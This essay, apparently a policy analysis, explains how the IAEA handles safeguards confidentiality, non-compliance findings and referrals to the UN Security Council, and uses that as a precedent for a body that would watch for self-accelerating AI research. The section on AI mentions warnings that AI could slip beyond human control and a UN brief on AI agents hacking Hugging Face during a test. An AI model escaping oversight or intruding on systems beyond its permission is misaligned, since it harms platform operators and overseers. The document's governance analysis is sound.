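# Reporting nuclear safeguards breaches to the UN Security Council as a precedent for warnings about self-accelerating AI research

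## The nuclear inspectorate, the Security Council and the AI question

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957, that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, cover accounting, inspection and monitoring, and most of the work is confidential. When the agency's governing board finds that a state has breached its obligations, it can report that state to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise war. The board reported North Korea in 1993, and Iran in 2006 and again in September 2026.

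Several prominent people in AI and diplomacy have suggested that AI may need an agency like the nuclear inspectorate. The nuclear record bears most directly on a situation in which an international body holds confidential data from AI companies and sees that research at one of them has begun to speed itself up. The body would have to decide whom to tell, and somebody would then have to decide how to respond.

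### The treaty and the safeguards agreement

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) rests on a bargain between two classes of state. It recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had all tested a weapon before 1967, as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, Article IV protects the right of all parties to use nuclear energy peacefully, and Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons complain that the five have not honoured this commitment, and the grievance affects much of the politics in Vienna.

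Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards so that others can check its promise not to build a bomb. The safeguards cover all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in its peaceful nuclear activities, anywhere under its control. The state signs a safeguards agreement, a separate treaty with the IAEA that sets what it must declare and what inspectors may see. It keeps national accounts of its nuclear material, names an authority to deal with the agency, and declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find.

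Inspectors check a state's declaration for two things, which UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) calls correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if the listed material is there in the stated amounts, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Completeness is much harder to establish because inspectors are searching for things nobody has told them about. Olli Heinonen, who wrote the study and once headed the IAEA's safeguards department, says that finding a clandestine plant usually takes intelligence capabilities the agency does not have. The agency relies partly on satellite images, scientific publications and tips from governments. States can also sign an Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives the agency access to more sites and information. None of the eight states whose breaches had reached the agency's board by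 2020 had one in force at the time.

The five nuclear-weapon states are exempt from most of these safeguards because their agreements with the IAEA are voluntary offers. Comprehensive safeguards apply to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons.

### Who does what in Vienna

Under the IAEA's founding Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which reports to the Security Council. Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, regards this procedure as rather naive. In practice, according to his *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), people at every step judge whether to pass the matter on.

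The inspectors belong to the Secretariat, the agency's staff, and now work in teams with analysts. The Deputy Director General who heads their department, a post the Statute does not mention, decides whether a suspicion is strong enough to refer to the Director General. The Director General then chooses whether to settle it privately with the state or bring it to the Board. He is a diplomat as much as an administrator, and he owes his post to governments. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Board selects him by a two-thirds majority, and the agency's full membership has to approve.

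The Board of Governors consists of 35 member states. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Governors represent their governments and vote accordingly. The Board decides, on the Secretariat's evidence, whether a state is in non-compliance, meaning that it has breached its safeguards agreement. UNIDIR points out that the IAEA has authority to rule only on whether a state has met its safeguards obligations, not on whether it has kept all its promises under the NPT. The Board can therefore find that a country hid uranium without finding that the country was building a bomb.

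The Board's own penalties are light. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for equipment back, or suspend the state's rights as a member. Stronger penalties have to come from the Security Council. Findlay notes that the Board has tended to avoid using its own penalties, since an angry government might leave the agency and perhaps the treaty too, and inspectors would then lose sight of its nuclear programme.

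### What the Security Council can do with a case

The Security Council has fifteen members. Ten serve two-year terms and five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the same five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. A substantive resolution needs at least nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain.

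The Council does not have to act on what the Board sends it. Findlay describes a range of responses, the weakest of which is to ignore the case, as the Council did for some years with North Korea. The mildest positive step is a presidential statement, which the Council's president issues on behalf of the members. It is not binding, and it tends to be cautious because all fifteen members must consent to it. The next strongest response is a resolution, in which the Council normally tells the state in a nuclear case to cooperate with the inspectors and may ask the Director General for regular progress reports.

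The Council can adopt a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to the peace, and make compliance mandatory for every UN member, including the accused state. It can impose sanctions on a whole economy or on a country's leaders, and tighten them in later resolutions. Sanctions depend on each national government enforcing them at home. As a last resort, the Council can authorise military force.

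Any permanent member can veto these resolutions, so one with a stake in the accused state can limit the response to statements, however good the IAEA's evidence. The Council is seldom taken by surprise, though, because the five permanent members are also prominent on the IAEA Board. Findlay describes the moves of the two bodies as carefully choreographed, and a government that intends to block action in the Council has usually made its position clear at the Board. When the Council is deadlocked, smaller groups of states have sometimes negotiated with the country directly and then asked the IAEA to verify the deal, as happened with North Korea and Iran.

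### "Report" and "referral"

Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board "reports" a country to the Security Council. Diplomats and journalists generally say "refers", and Directors General have said "referral" too, to the annoyance of their legal advisers. The lawyers care about the difference because "refer" suggests that the Board hands the case over and then, in Findlay's paraphrase of the common view, washes its hands of it. Legally, the Board informs the Council and goes on dealing with the case itself. Inspectors keep working where the state lets them, and the Director General keeps reporting, even after the Council has imposed sanctions. The Council has only once considered giving a nuclear file to another body, the UN Special Commission on Iraq in 1991, and it left that file with the IAEA.

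"Report" is also ambiguous, as Findlay observes. One can report the weather or report a burglary to the police. The Secretariat does both kinds of reporting, but the Board, when it writes to the Council, acts much more like the person who calls the police. "Referral" has remained in use because it conveys that seriousness, and it works as long as it means the Board's report of a case to the Security Council, with the case remaining open in Vienna.

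### The AI question

Self-accelerating AI research is research in which AI systems do enough of the work that each advance speeds up the next. For example, a company might take twelve months to produce a new model, which then does so much of the research that its successor arrives in eight months and the one after that in five, without additional staff or computer chips. If AI wrote most of the company's code but each new model still took twelve months, the company would have automated a great deal of labour, but its research would not be self-accelerating.

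The worry that self-accelerating AI research could outrun the people supervising it has already come up at the Security Council. AI executives briefed the Council on 23 September 2026 amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control, according to the Reuters story in BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, named two main dangers at the meeting, misuse and a loss of control if capabilities accelerate beyond what developers can manage, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

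An outsider would have trouble spotting such a loop because the company holds the evidence: how long experiments take, how much of the work the models do, and how much computing power each improvement uses. One proposed solution is a "holder", an international body that would receive such confidential data from AI developers. The holder is hypothetical, as no worldwide institution had this mandate in early December 2026.

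The United Nations has two new bodies for AI, but neither is an inspectorate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence. Its first thematic brief examined how AI agents hacked the online platform Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had started (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum that brought governments, companies and academics to Geneva for two days of talks in July 2026 (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks and to put independent oversight in place (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

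Discussions of AI governance often refer to the IAEA. Guterres said in 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by it, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the comparison the same year. At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Altman again said that the world may need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate on AI, and above all one that can respond quickly as circumstances change. Neither Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) nor the agency report in The Standard records him mentioning inspectors or the Security Council, so his remark is better read as a call for coordination than as a design. Amodei came closer to the nuclear model in September, when he asked the Council for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced AI.

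Others use the nuclear comparison more loosely. Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, wants states to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons, and thinks this depends on an understanding between the United States and China, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy doubts that an AI counterpart of the IAEA will come about, because the spread of the technology is so hard to control.

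The US position is the more immediate obstacle. The day before Altman and Amodei spoke to the Council, President Donald Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). The companies' plans would not necessarily create a UN agency either. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published proposals in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, though they disagreed about Washington's role in it. Such a body might become a holder of sorts, but its leading member would also be the host state of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The host state is the one where the companies operate and whose law governs them, although Google's DeepMind unit is based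 in London.

The IAEA's comprehensive inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and no permanent member of the Security Council has ever been referred to the Council. The leading AI developers are American and Chinese, so if a holder ever warned about one of them, the host state would very probably have a veto.

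## Who is told what before a case reaches the Security Council

Inspectors and diplomats have often discussed a nuclear case in private for months or years before the Security Council hears about it. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Director General and staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn on the job, or take instructions from any government. Inspectors who find something troubling must tell their superiors in Vienna and keep it from officials in their home country.

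The safeguards agreement also bars the agency as a whole from publishing, or passing to any state, organisation or person, any information it obtains in carrying out the agreement. The agency may give specific information to the Board of Governors and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as far as its duties under the agreement require. The Board may publish summary figures on nuclear material if the countries concerned agree. Officials call these restrictions safeguards confidentiality. The confidentiality clause comes from INFCIRC/153, the model text for all comprehensive agreements, and Iran's agreement with the IAEA repeats it almost word for word.

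The exception for the Board is significant because its members are governments, and some may be rivals of the country under suspicion. All members are entitled to read what the Director General reports. An organization that held AI data and had a similar board would have the same problem. It could keep a company's figures out of the newspapers, but a serious warning would still reach governments whose own companies compete with the one under suspicion.

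In 1984, American participants in the negotiations over the model agreement wrote a review of them. The US government classified it out of respect for the IAEA's restrictions on Board deliberations, as Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards*. The review became public in the 1990s, but the IAEA's official records of the negotiations are still unavailable.

### From the plant to the Director General

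A case usually begins with a discrepancy between what a state declared and what inspectors measured. The plant's operator or an official from the national nuclear authority is generally the first person outside the agency to hear of it, because inspectors try to clear up the problem during the inspection. Since the early 1990s, when the agency discovered that it had missed Iraq's weapons programme, it has encouraged inspectors to ask questions on the spot without consulting headquarters. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the inspector briefs a section head in Vienna, who reports to the division director and the Deputy Director General for safeguards.

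The state also receives a routine letter, usually after each inspection. This "90(a) statement", named after a paragraph of the model agreement, sets out what the inspectors did at each plant and what they found, including any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. A "90(b) statement" gives the agency's conclusions for the whole period between two stocktakings. Each state chooses who receives its letters. Findlay notes that Australia's go to its nuclear regulator, while countries with little or no nuclear material often prefer the foreign ministry. The ambassador in Vienna gets a copy, and the state does not have to reply.

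Meanwhile the Safeguards Department can ask the national authorities for an explanation, more documents or further access. It has sometimes called the extra access a "visit" to make it less politically sensitive. Every month the Deputy Director General signs a running list of unresolved problems and sends it to the Director General. Most entries are minor, and many involve broken equipment or an inspection that did not take place for logistical reasons.

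A serious case can look minor on such a list. In North Korea, inspectors initially found a difference of 60 grams between the nuclear material they measured and the amount the country had reported, which was below the agency's technical threshold of 100 grams for a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, then an inspector on the case, wanted to tell the Director General anyway, because he strongly suspected that there was more undeclared material and the North Koreans had been evasive. The safeguards staff argued at some length before telling the Director General.

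The Director General can then approach the state at a higher level. He may summon the ambassador and hand over a diplomatic note, or write to a minister or the head of government. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the agency from 1997 to 2009, flew to Libya early in the Libyan case. He also made less formal approaches. Findlay gathers from ElBaradei's memoirs that he would "bump into" diplomats at international meetings to deliver a warning, and he once sent an appeal to Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, through a businessman who knew Assad. Directors General have sometimes consulted other member states at this stage, which has caused controversy.

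### Why the early steps are quiet

The agency first tries to settle a problem at the lowest political level it can. Many breaches are inadvertent, and a government will find it easier to correct one if it can avoid public embarrassment. The inspectors may also be wrong. They once told Australia that it did not have to declare certain material, and when inspectors later found the material, the Secretariat considered recording it as an anomaly. It reconsidered after Australia protested. An announcement at the outset would have publicly accused Australia over material that inspectors had told it not to worry about declaring.

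Privacy can also give a guilty government time to remove evidence. Heinonen makes this complaint about ElBaradei, who sometimes suggested waiting for clearer facts before going to the Board. South Korean officials delayed inspectors by refusing them access to a laboratory. They said the country had signed the Additional Protocol but not yet ratified it, and told the inspectors to come back in a year. The refusal was legally defensible, but Carlson pointed out to Findlay that a year was long enough to erase any evidence.

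Secrecy also makes it hard to judge afterwards whether the agency waited too long. Heinonen says there were suspicions about South Korea at least ten years before anyone acted on them, but other former safeguards staff dispute this. Outsiders have no record from the time to check either account against.

### What the Board hears

The Director General often raises a case with the Board orally before putting anything in writing. This alerts the governors without committing him to a formal position. In Romania's case in 1992, he made only an oral report because the agency had already resolved the matter.

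Before a Board meeting, safeguards experts usually hold a technical briefing, where they can discuss evidence they would rather not put on paper and find out how strong a conclusion the governors are likely to support. The accused state may be in the room. When experts briefed the Board on Syria in February 2010, the Syrian ambassador and the head of Syria's atomic energy commission attended but said nothing. Syria had refused an inspection of a small research reactor in Damascus, and a governor's delegation asked whether this broke its safeguards agreement. The agency's legal adviser replied that a flat refusal would not be consistent with Syria's obligations, then quickly added that he understood the two sides were discussing a new date. According to an American diplomatic cable later published by WikiLeaks, delegations friendly to the United States thought he had stopped himself halfway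 through the word "violation".

The Safeguards Department drafts the written report, and the Director General issues it. How much the draft is edited depends on who holds the post. By one account, Hans Blix left the drafts alone because he had already consulted everyone. His successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked for early drafts, and his advisers reworked the language because he believed that a breach had to be put in its wider context. Tariq Rauf, who worked at the agency under ElBaradei, says ElBaradei never substantially altered a report. The next Director General, Yukiya Amano, reportedly cared more about the conclusions than the wording. Some safeguards experts resent this editing and think the facts need no interpretation, but the Director General has to defend the report before governments that will look for any weakness in it.

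These reports are restricted documents unless the Board releases them. By Findlay's count in 2015, the public could read all 65 written reports on Iraq and all 53 on Iran, but only 23 of about 57 on North Korea. The first North Korea report was still secret after more than twenty years.

The public may also learn of a problem without learning which country it concerns. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the agency could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan. He stressed that he was not alleging a breach. The report put pressure on both governments, and they accepted additional safeguards. Within nine months he told the Board of significant progress. The agency's published annual report for 1982 described the episode but named neither country.

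A finding of non-compliance goes to all IAEA members and the UN General Assembly as well as to the Security Council. The Director General prepares the report, but the Board can indicate how seriously it wants the Council to take the finding. The Board reported Romania and Libya "for information purposes only", so the Council did nothing, according to *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016).

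The agency can also inform the Council without a finding of non-compliance. Under Article III.B.4 of the Statute, it must notify the Council when its work raises a question within the Council's competence. Findlay thinks this provision could be used where there is serious concern and strong suspicion but no watertight evidence.

### Leaks and the annual report

The Board began publishing its reports on Iran after restricted documents had leaked repeatedly. Raw findings can leak too. In 2008 the press obtained laboratory results from samples that inspectors had taken at a bombed site in Syria, and the Syrian government complained that somebody was using the agency's work for political purposes.

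Of the safeguards documents that tend to leak, the annual Safeguards Implementation Report covers the most countries. The Board first requested it in 1974. The Secretariat circulates it to member states for official use only, and since 2000 the Board has released a short statement drawn from it. The full report summarises the well-known cases but usually does not name other offenders. The edition covering 2013 recorded that some states had delayed inspectors' access or restricted their sampling, and that one had refused extra access until it held high-level talks with the agency. Another 48 states had together failed to send 1,202 declarations due under the Additional Protocol.

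An annex to the same edition did give each country's rate of late reporting. Brazil and Denmark were late with 42 per cent of their reports, New Zealand with 87 per cent and Venezuela with all of them. Somebody posted the document online and the next edition omitted the column, two events that Findlay suspects are connected.

He wants the agency to publish the whole report. He argues that a state's failure to let inspectors in on time or keep proper accounts is not a commercial secret, and that the leaked editions embarrassed governments without breaching safeguards confidentiality. He also objects that Iran has faced repeated public criticism for refusing to supply early design information on new plants, while the agency has shielded other states that did the same.

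Exposure seems to have had some effect. The edition for 2012 singled out eight states for especially poor reporting. Within a year of its leak, five of them (Greece, Ireland, Mexico, Portugal and Uruguay) cleared their entire backlog of declarations, having owed between 14 and 17 reports each. Publicity may therefore speed up neglected paperwork, but nobody suspected those countries of building a bomb, so these cases are weak evidence of how a government with something to hide would react.

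The main argument against publication is that states would share less information. Much of their cooperation is voluntary, including joining the Additional Protocol, and a government that expects its answers to appear in the press has an incentive to answer less fully. Syria had presented its admission of inspectors to the bombed site as a gesture of transparency, and the leaked results gave it a grievance. But Syria's case is a poor test of the argument, because the Board later concluded that Syria had secretly built a reactor there, which gave it other reasons to obstruct the inquiry.

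The objection applies much more strongly to publishing what a state tells the agency than to publishing the fact that the state told it nothing, or told it late. A better reason for caution is that the state may not be to blame. Canada once found that an edition of the report listed safeguards goals as unmet on its territory without mentioning what Canada says was the cause, a shortage of agency inspectors. Some IAEA officials say Canada was partly at fault. Laercio Vinhas, who chaired the Board in 2015, suggested warning states before publication so that they could respond.

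The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's air travel agency, already does something similar. It posts inspection results for each country online, but since 2014 it has kept new findings of significant safety concerns on a members-only site for 90 days before making them public. The inspected country may add its comments.

### Intelligence from other governments

Information that a state has supplied about itself is relatively easy to handle. The state knows what it declared, can correct mistakes, and has a written promise of confidentiality. Other governments can choose what intelligence to hand over, since under Article VIII of the Statute members "should" give the agency whatever information they judge helpful. They sometimes insist that the agency not show it to the public or to other member states, because disclosure could endanger an informant or reveal what a spy satellite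 can see.

These conditions put the accused state at a disadvantage, since it cannot rebut evidence it has not seen. They also put the agency in a difficult position, because governments may have their own motives for supplying material, and some of it is false. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, inspectors had to deal with fake documents purporting to show that Iraq had bought uranium from Niger.

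Since 1991 the agency has also used such intelligence, including the satellite images shown to the Board in 1993 and material on Iran's alleged weapons research. In the Iran case, the Secretariat began attaching standard caveats about how credible it considered the information. Findlay encourages the Secretariat to develop these caveats further.

The Syrian case shows how intelligence and inspection can work together, and how governments can make this harder. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007 because it suspected the building was a reactor, then declined to give the IAEA its evidence. ElBaradei told the Israeli ambassador that Israel should be "deplored" for preventing the agency from checking the allegation when it first arose. The ambassador accused the agency of political bias. In 2010 Egypt's ambassador, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing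 countries, asked why there were no satellite images of the site from the six weeks after the attack.

In May 2011 the Secretariat concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It used a photograph and satellite imagery from member states, along with uranium particles from its own samples and its own analysis of the site's layout, water and electricity supply. The governors therefore did not have to rely entirely on another country's intelligence service.

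### Iran's accusations

Iran has accused the agency of leaking information and of bias. In November 2026, its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that pressure from the United States and Europe had led to repeated leaks of IAEA reports to Western media before their official release. He called this a structural and intentional flaw in the agency's management, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), an article from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. Findlay's account shows that early leaks have been a problem for years. The leaks do not prove that the agency's managers are responsible, because dozens of governments also receive the documents.

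Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made a graver accusation the same month. He told the Russian broadcaster RT that the Director General, Rafael Grossi, had in effect become one of Iran's enemies and was passing information to them. *İran*, a report by the Turkish state agency Anadolu Ajansı, describes the information as secret or sensitive. *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), by the Cuban state agency Prensa Latina, gives no example of such information.

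If Grossi had privately given inspection data to a foreign government, he would have broken the safeguards agreement. But the United States already sees what he reports to the Board, because it has a seat there. The United States and Israel attacked Iran together in February 2026, and details of a nuclear site may help a government plan a strike. Iran therefore has reason to worry about what Board members see, even if the charge against Grossi is unfounded.

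The complaints of bias concern how Grossi and other governments respond to events. In letters that the IAEA circulated in June 2025, Eslami accused Grossi of inaction over Israeli attacks on Iran and threatened legal measures. Dunya News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Baghaei objected to some countries using the agency's reports to build legal cases against others. PressTV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026) reports that in November the mission accused Grossi of a double standard over the attacks.

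The IAEA did not immediately respond to Eslami's accusation about sharing information, Prensa Latina reported. Grossi complains that the agency has too little information. In September he told the Board that the agency's lack of knowledge about Iran's programme was a "serious proliferation concern" and had to be rectified, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. By then inspectors had been unable to verify the programme for more than a year.

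## What counts as non-compliance, and who decides

In September 2026, Grossi complained that the agency knows too little about Iran's programme. This matters legally because, under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot rule out that the state diverted nuclear material to weapons, even without proof that it did.

A country can be referred to the Security Council for non-compliance even if inspectors have not caught it building a bomb. Governments have never agreed on a definition of "non-compliance", and the term appears in neither the NPT nor the standard safeguards agreement. The IAEA's glossary, which has no legal status, defines it as a state's violation of its safeguards agreement, a definition Findlay considers circular.

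### Discrepancies, breaches, doubt and proof

Inspectors routinely find discrepancies, which the glossary describes as inconsistencies within a plant's records, or between those records and what the state reported or the inspectors observed. Many have innocent causes. A discrepancy becomes an "anomaly" if it involves what the agency calls a significant quantity, roughly enough material for one bomb. Seals that have been tampered with and refusals to admit inspectors are also anomalies. The state has to explain an anomaly, but the agency has not yet accused it of anything.

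A breach is a failure to do something the agreement requires, such as declaring a batch of uranium or submitting the design of a new reactor. Breaches range from a late form to a hidden enrichment plant, and experts disagree about how serious one must be to count as non-compliance. Carlson reserves the term for a material breach, which in treaty law means violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, is stricter. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he sees no real difference between breaching an obligation to comply and being in non-compliance. In his view, a failure to declare nuclear material has to qualify if it continues for a long time or if officials deliberately conceal it.

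The agency's inability to verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material is alone a legal basis for referral, but it is unclear when this basis applies. Peter Jenkins, a former British governor on the Board, discusses the problem in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* (2010). It could apply only where a state has withheld cooperation, or wherever inspectors lack sufficient grounds to say that no diversion occurred.

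Proof of a weapons effort is much harder to obtain. The agency told its members in 1995 that absolute proof was impossible either way and that it had to draw reasonable inferences. The negotiators of the standard agreement had anticipated this in paragraph 28, under which safeguards exist to detect the diversion of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The agency therefore does not have to find a bomb or a bomb workshop. Carlson says the Board cannot conclude that a state diverted material merely because nobody knows where it went. The evidence has to make diversion more likely than not, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

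A referral therefore requires more than a discrepancy but less than proof of a weapons effort. The Board usually refers a state after deciding that it has seriously breached its agreement, or that the agency cannot verify that nothing was diverted. Jenkins's Arms Control Association article reviews the five non-compliance findings the Board had made by 2010. Governors had accepted evidence, or even grounds for suspicion, rather than requiring proof. They had looked for signs that a state wanted the ability to build weapons, without requiring evidence that it intended to build them.

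### Three routes to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute contains the procedure that Findlay calls naive. It uses the word "shall" at every step, from the inspectors' first report to the Board's report to the Security Council. The Board must also call on the state to remedy the breach. The drafters wrote the article in the 1950s with the agency's own projects in mind, because they expected these to be its main work. Governments later came to read it as covering all safeguards agreements.

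Paragraph 19 of the standard agreement dates from the early 1970s and refers back to Article XII.C, but an inability to verify is enough to trigger it. Article III.B.4 of the Statute requires no breach. Findlay suggests that its drafters had other dangers in mind, such as a breakdown of the safeguards system, and that the article might also cover a state that leaves the NPT to build weapons.

| Provision | Trigger | What follows | Where the Board has a choice |
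|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, Article XII.C | The Board finds that non-compliance has occurred | The Board "shall report the non-compliance" to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly | Whether to make the finding, and when to send the report, as there is no deadline |
| Standard agreement, paragraph 19 | The Board finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no material went to weapons | The Board "may make the reports provided for" in Article XII.C, after giving the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it | Whether to make the finding and, on one reading, whether to report at all |
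| Statute, Article III.B.4 | The agency's work raises a question within the Council's competence | The agency "shall notify" the Council | Whether the matter bears on international peace and security |

The Board can use more than one route at once. When it found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, it cited Article XII.C and added that Iran's activities had raised questions within the Council's competence. Its 1993 resolution on North Korea cited both Article XII.C and paragraph 19, which Findlay interprets as a precaution.

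The Board can also act without going to the Security Council. Under paragraph 18, it can tell a state to take any step that is "essential and urgent" for verification. If the state refuses, the Board has a further reason to find it in non-compliance.

### "Shall" or "may"

The difference between the Statute's "shall" and the agreement's "may" has led to a dispute over whether the Board must report a state it has found non-compliant. The IAEA's lawyers concluded in November 2003 that the Board could choose whether to report. According to Findlay, the Secretariat did not share this conclusion with the Board.

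Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal adviser, defends the lawyers' reading. She argues that the Statute's safeguards provisions take effect only through the agreements states sign, so the agreement governs what happens after a breach. She also points out that some states have safeguards agreements without belonging to the IAEA, and argues that a report on such a state cannot depend on a Statute the state never joined. Her opponents reply that the Statute binds the Board whatever the agency has agreed with a particular state, and that even the agreements with non-members refer to Article XII.C.

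Carlson thinks the word "may" in paragraph 19 lets the Board report doubtful cases but does not release it from its duty to report clear ones. He relies on the 1984 review by American participants in the negotiations. According to the review, the negotiators worried that the agency would seldom be able to prove diversion, so they wrote the paragraph to let the Board report a state without proof.

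The Secretariat also says the negotiating records show that the negotiators wanted to preserve the agency's rights under Article XII.C while giving it more flexibility over its conclusions and their consequences. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because those records are still closed. Carlson's reading better explains why the negotiators wanted the paragraph. The review behind his reading also carries some weight, because the Americans drew on the official records and participants from other countries checked the draft.

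The dispute has had less practical effect than one might expect. Up to 2011 the Board eventually reported every state it found in non-compliance, although it took more than four months to report Iran. When governors have not wanted to report a state, they have declined to find it non-compliant. Even Goldschmidt, who agrees that a finding obliges the Board to report, says the Board need not make a finding if it judges that the circumstances do not warrant one.

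### Why the Secretariat dropped the word

Hans Blix described Iraq, Romania and North Korea as being in non-compliance. Rockwood told Findlay that this caused little argument because the Board generally accepted in each case that non-compliance had occurred and that the Council should know.

In 2003 governments disagreed about whether Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General, should use the word "non-compliance" about Iran. The United States wanted him to use it because it would help bring about a referral to the Security Council, and other governments pressed the Secretariat to leave it out. When ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers, they told him he did not have to use it. Under paragraph 19 the Director General gives the Board "relevant information", which need not include a verdict. The lawyers also saw no difference in meaning between "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply".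 The Secretariat has avoided the word "non-compliance" ever since.

ElBaradei said he used synonyms for "non-compliance" "so as not to prejudice the Board". Findlay gives practical reasons for avoiding the term. If the Director General declared a state in non-compliance and the Board then disagreed, the Secretariat would lose credibility. A state may also cooperate sooner if it still has a chance of avoiding the label. And once a case reaches the Security Council, the agency often must do more inspections and write more reports without more money.

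Critics, including the Australian delegation, complained that the Secretariat had let politics influence a technical judgement. Findlay replies that the Secretariat may have avoided a political judgement by describing the facts and leaving that judgement to governments. This is a reasonable defence of the policy but a less convincing account of ElBaradei's motives. He feared that too much pressure would drive Iran out of the NPT. Jenkins recalls in an Arms Control Association article that, before the September 2005 vote, ElBaradei "made no secret" of trying to save the member states from a step he opposed.

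The Board was not bound by the Secretariat's wording, and it found Iran, Libya and Syria in non-compliance although the Director General had not used the term for any of them. Iran later used the omission to claim that its referral had no legal basis, because the inspectors had never concluded that there was non-compliance. Goldschmidt answers that the report on Libya did not use the word either, yet nobody doubted that Libya had broken its agreement.

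### Six cases

| State | What the agency reported | Director General's term | Board's decision | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Undeclared material and weapons-related work | Non-compliance | Finding; reported | It was already directing the case |
| Romania, 1992 | 100 milligrams of plutonium separated in secret in 1985 | Non-compliance | Finding in a chair's statement; reported for information | None |
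| Libya, 2004 | Secret enrichment work and weapon designs | Breach | Finding; reported for information | Statement welcoming Libya's cooperation |
| South Korea, 2004 | Unreported enrichment and plutonium experiments | Failures to report, of "serious concern" | No finding; not reported | None |
| Egypt, 2005 | Unreported uranium, thorium and experiments | Repeated failures, "a matter of concern" | No finding; not reported | None |
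| Syria, 2011 | A destroyed building that was "very likely" a reactor | No equivalent term | Finding; reported | None by 2015 |

Some sources count eight non-compliance cases and others six. By 2015 the Secretariat had reported eight states to the Board, the ones in the table plus North Korea and Iran. The Board found six in non-compliance, all except South Korea and Egypt, and Carlson counts only these. Jenkins's Arms Control Association article counts seven cases and five findings because he wrote it before the finding on Syria. Carlson dates the finding on Iran to 2006, the year of the referral, although the Board made it in September 2005.

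The Security Council took up Iraq's case before the IAEA Board did. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Council ordered the country to give up its weapons programmes. It relied on intelligence from member states and did not wait for the IAEA to verify a breach. Inspectors then uncovered undeclared nuclear work, and in July the Board made its first non-compliance finding and reported it to the Council, which already knew of the breach. The Council ended the agency's special mandate in Iraq in 2007 and lifted the last sanctions related to weapons of mass destruction in December 2010.

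The Board's decisions on Romania and South Korea are hard to reconcile. In 1992 Romania's new government disclosed that scientists had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Blix conceded that safeguards were not designed to detect such small quantities, but said this did not excuse states from keeping to their agreements. The Board agreed and informed the Council. In 2004 South Korea volunteered that its scientists had used lasers to produce about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Inspectors also learned of plutonium separation work from the early 1980s and of other unreported experiments. The Board made no finding of non-compliance against South Korea.

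The South Korean government said it had not known about or authorised the experiments. The Board noted that the quantities were small, that the government had cooperated and that there was no sign the work had continued. Goldschmidt objects that the experiments went on for a long time and that some of South Korea's early responses looked like concealment. South Korea had refused to acknowledge the plutonium work in 1999 and turned down requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. He thinks politics played a dominant role, because South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme and a referral would have been embarrassing.

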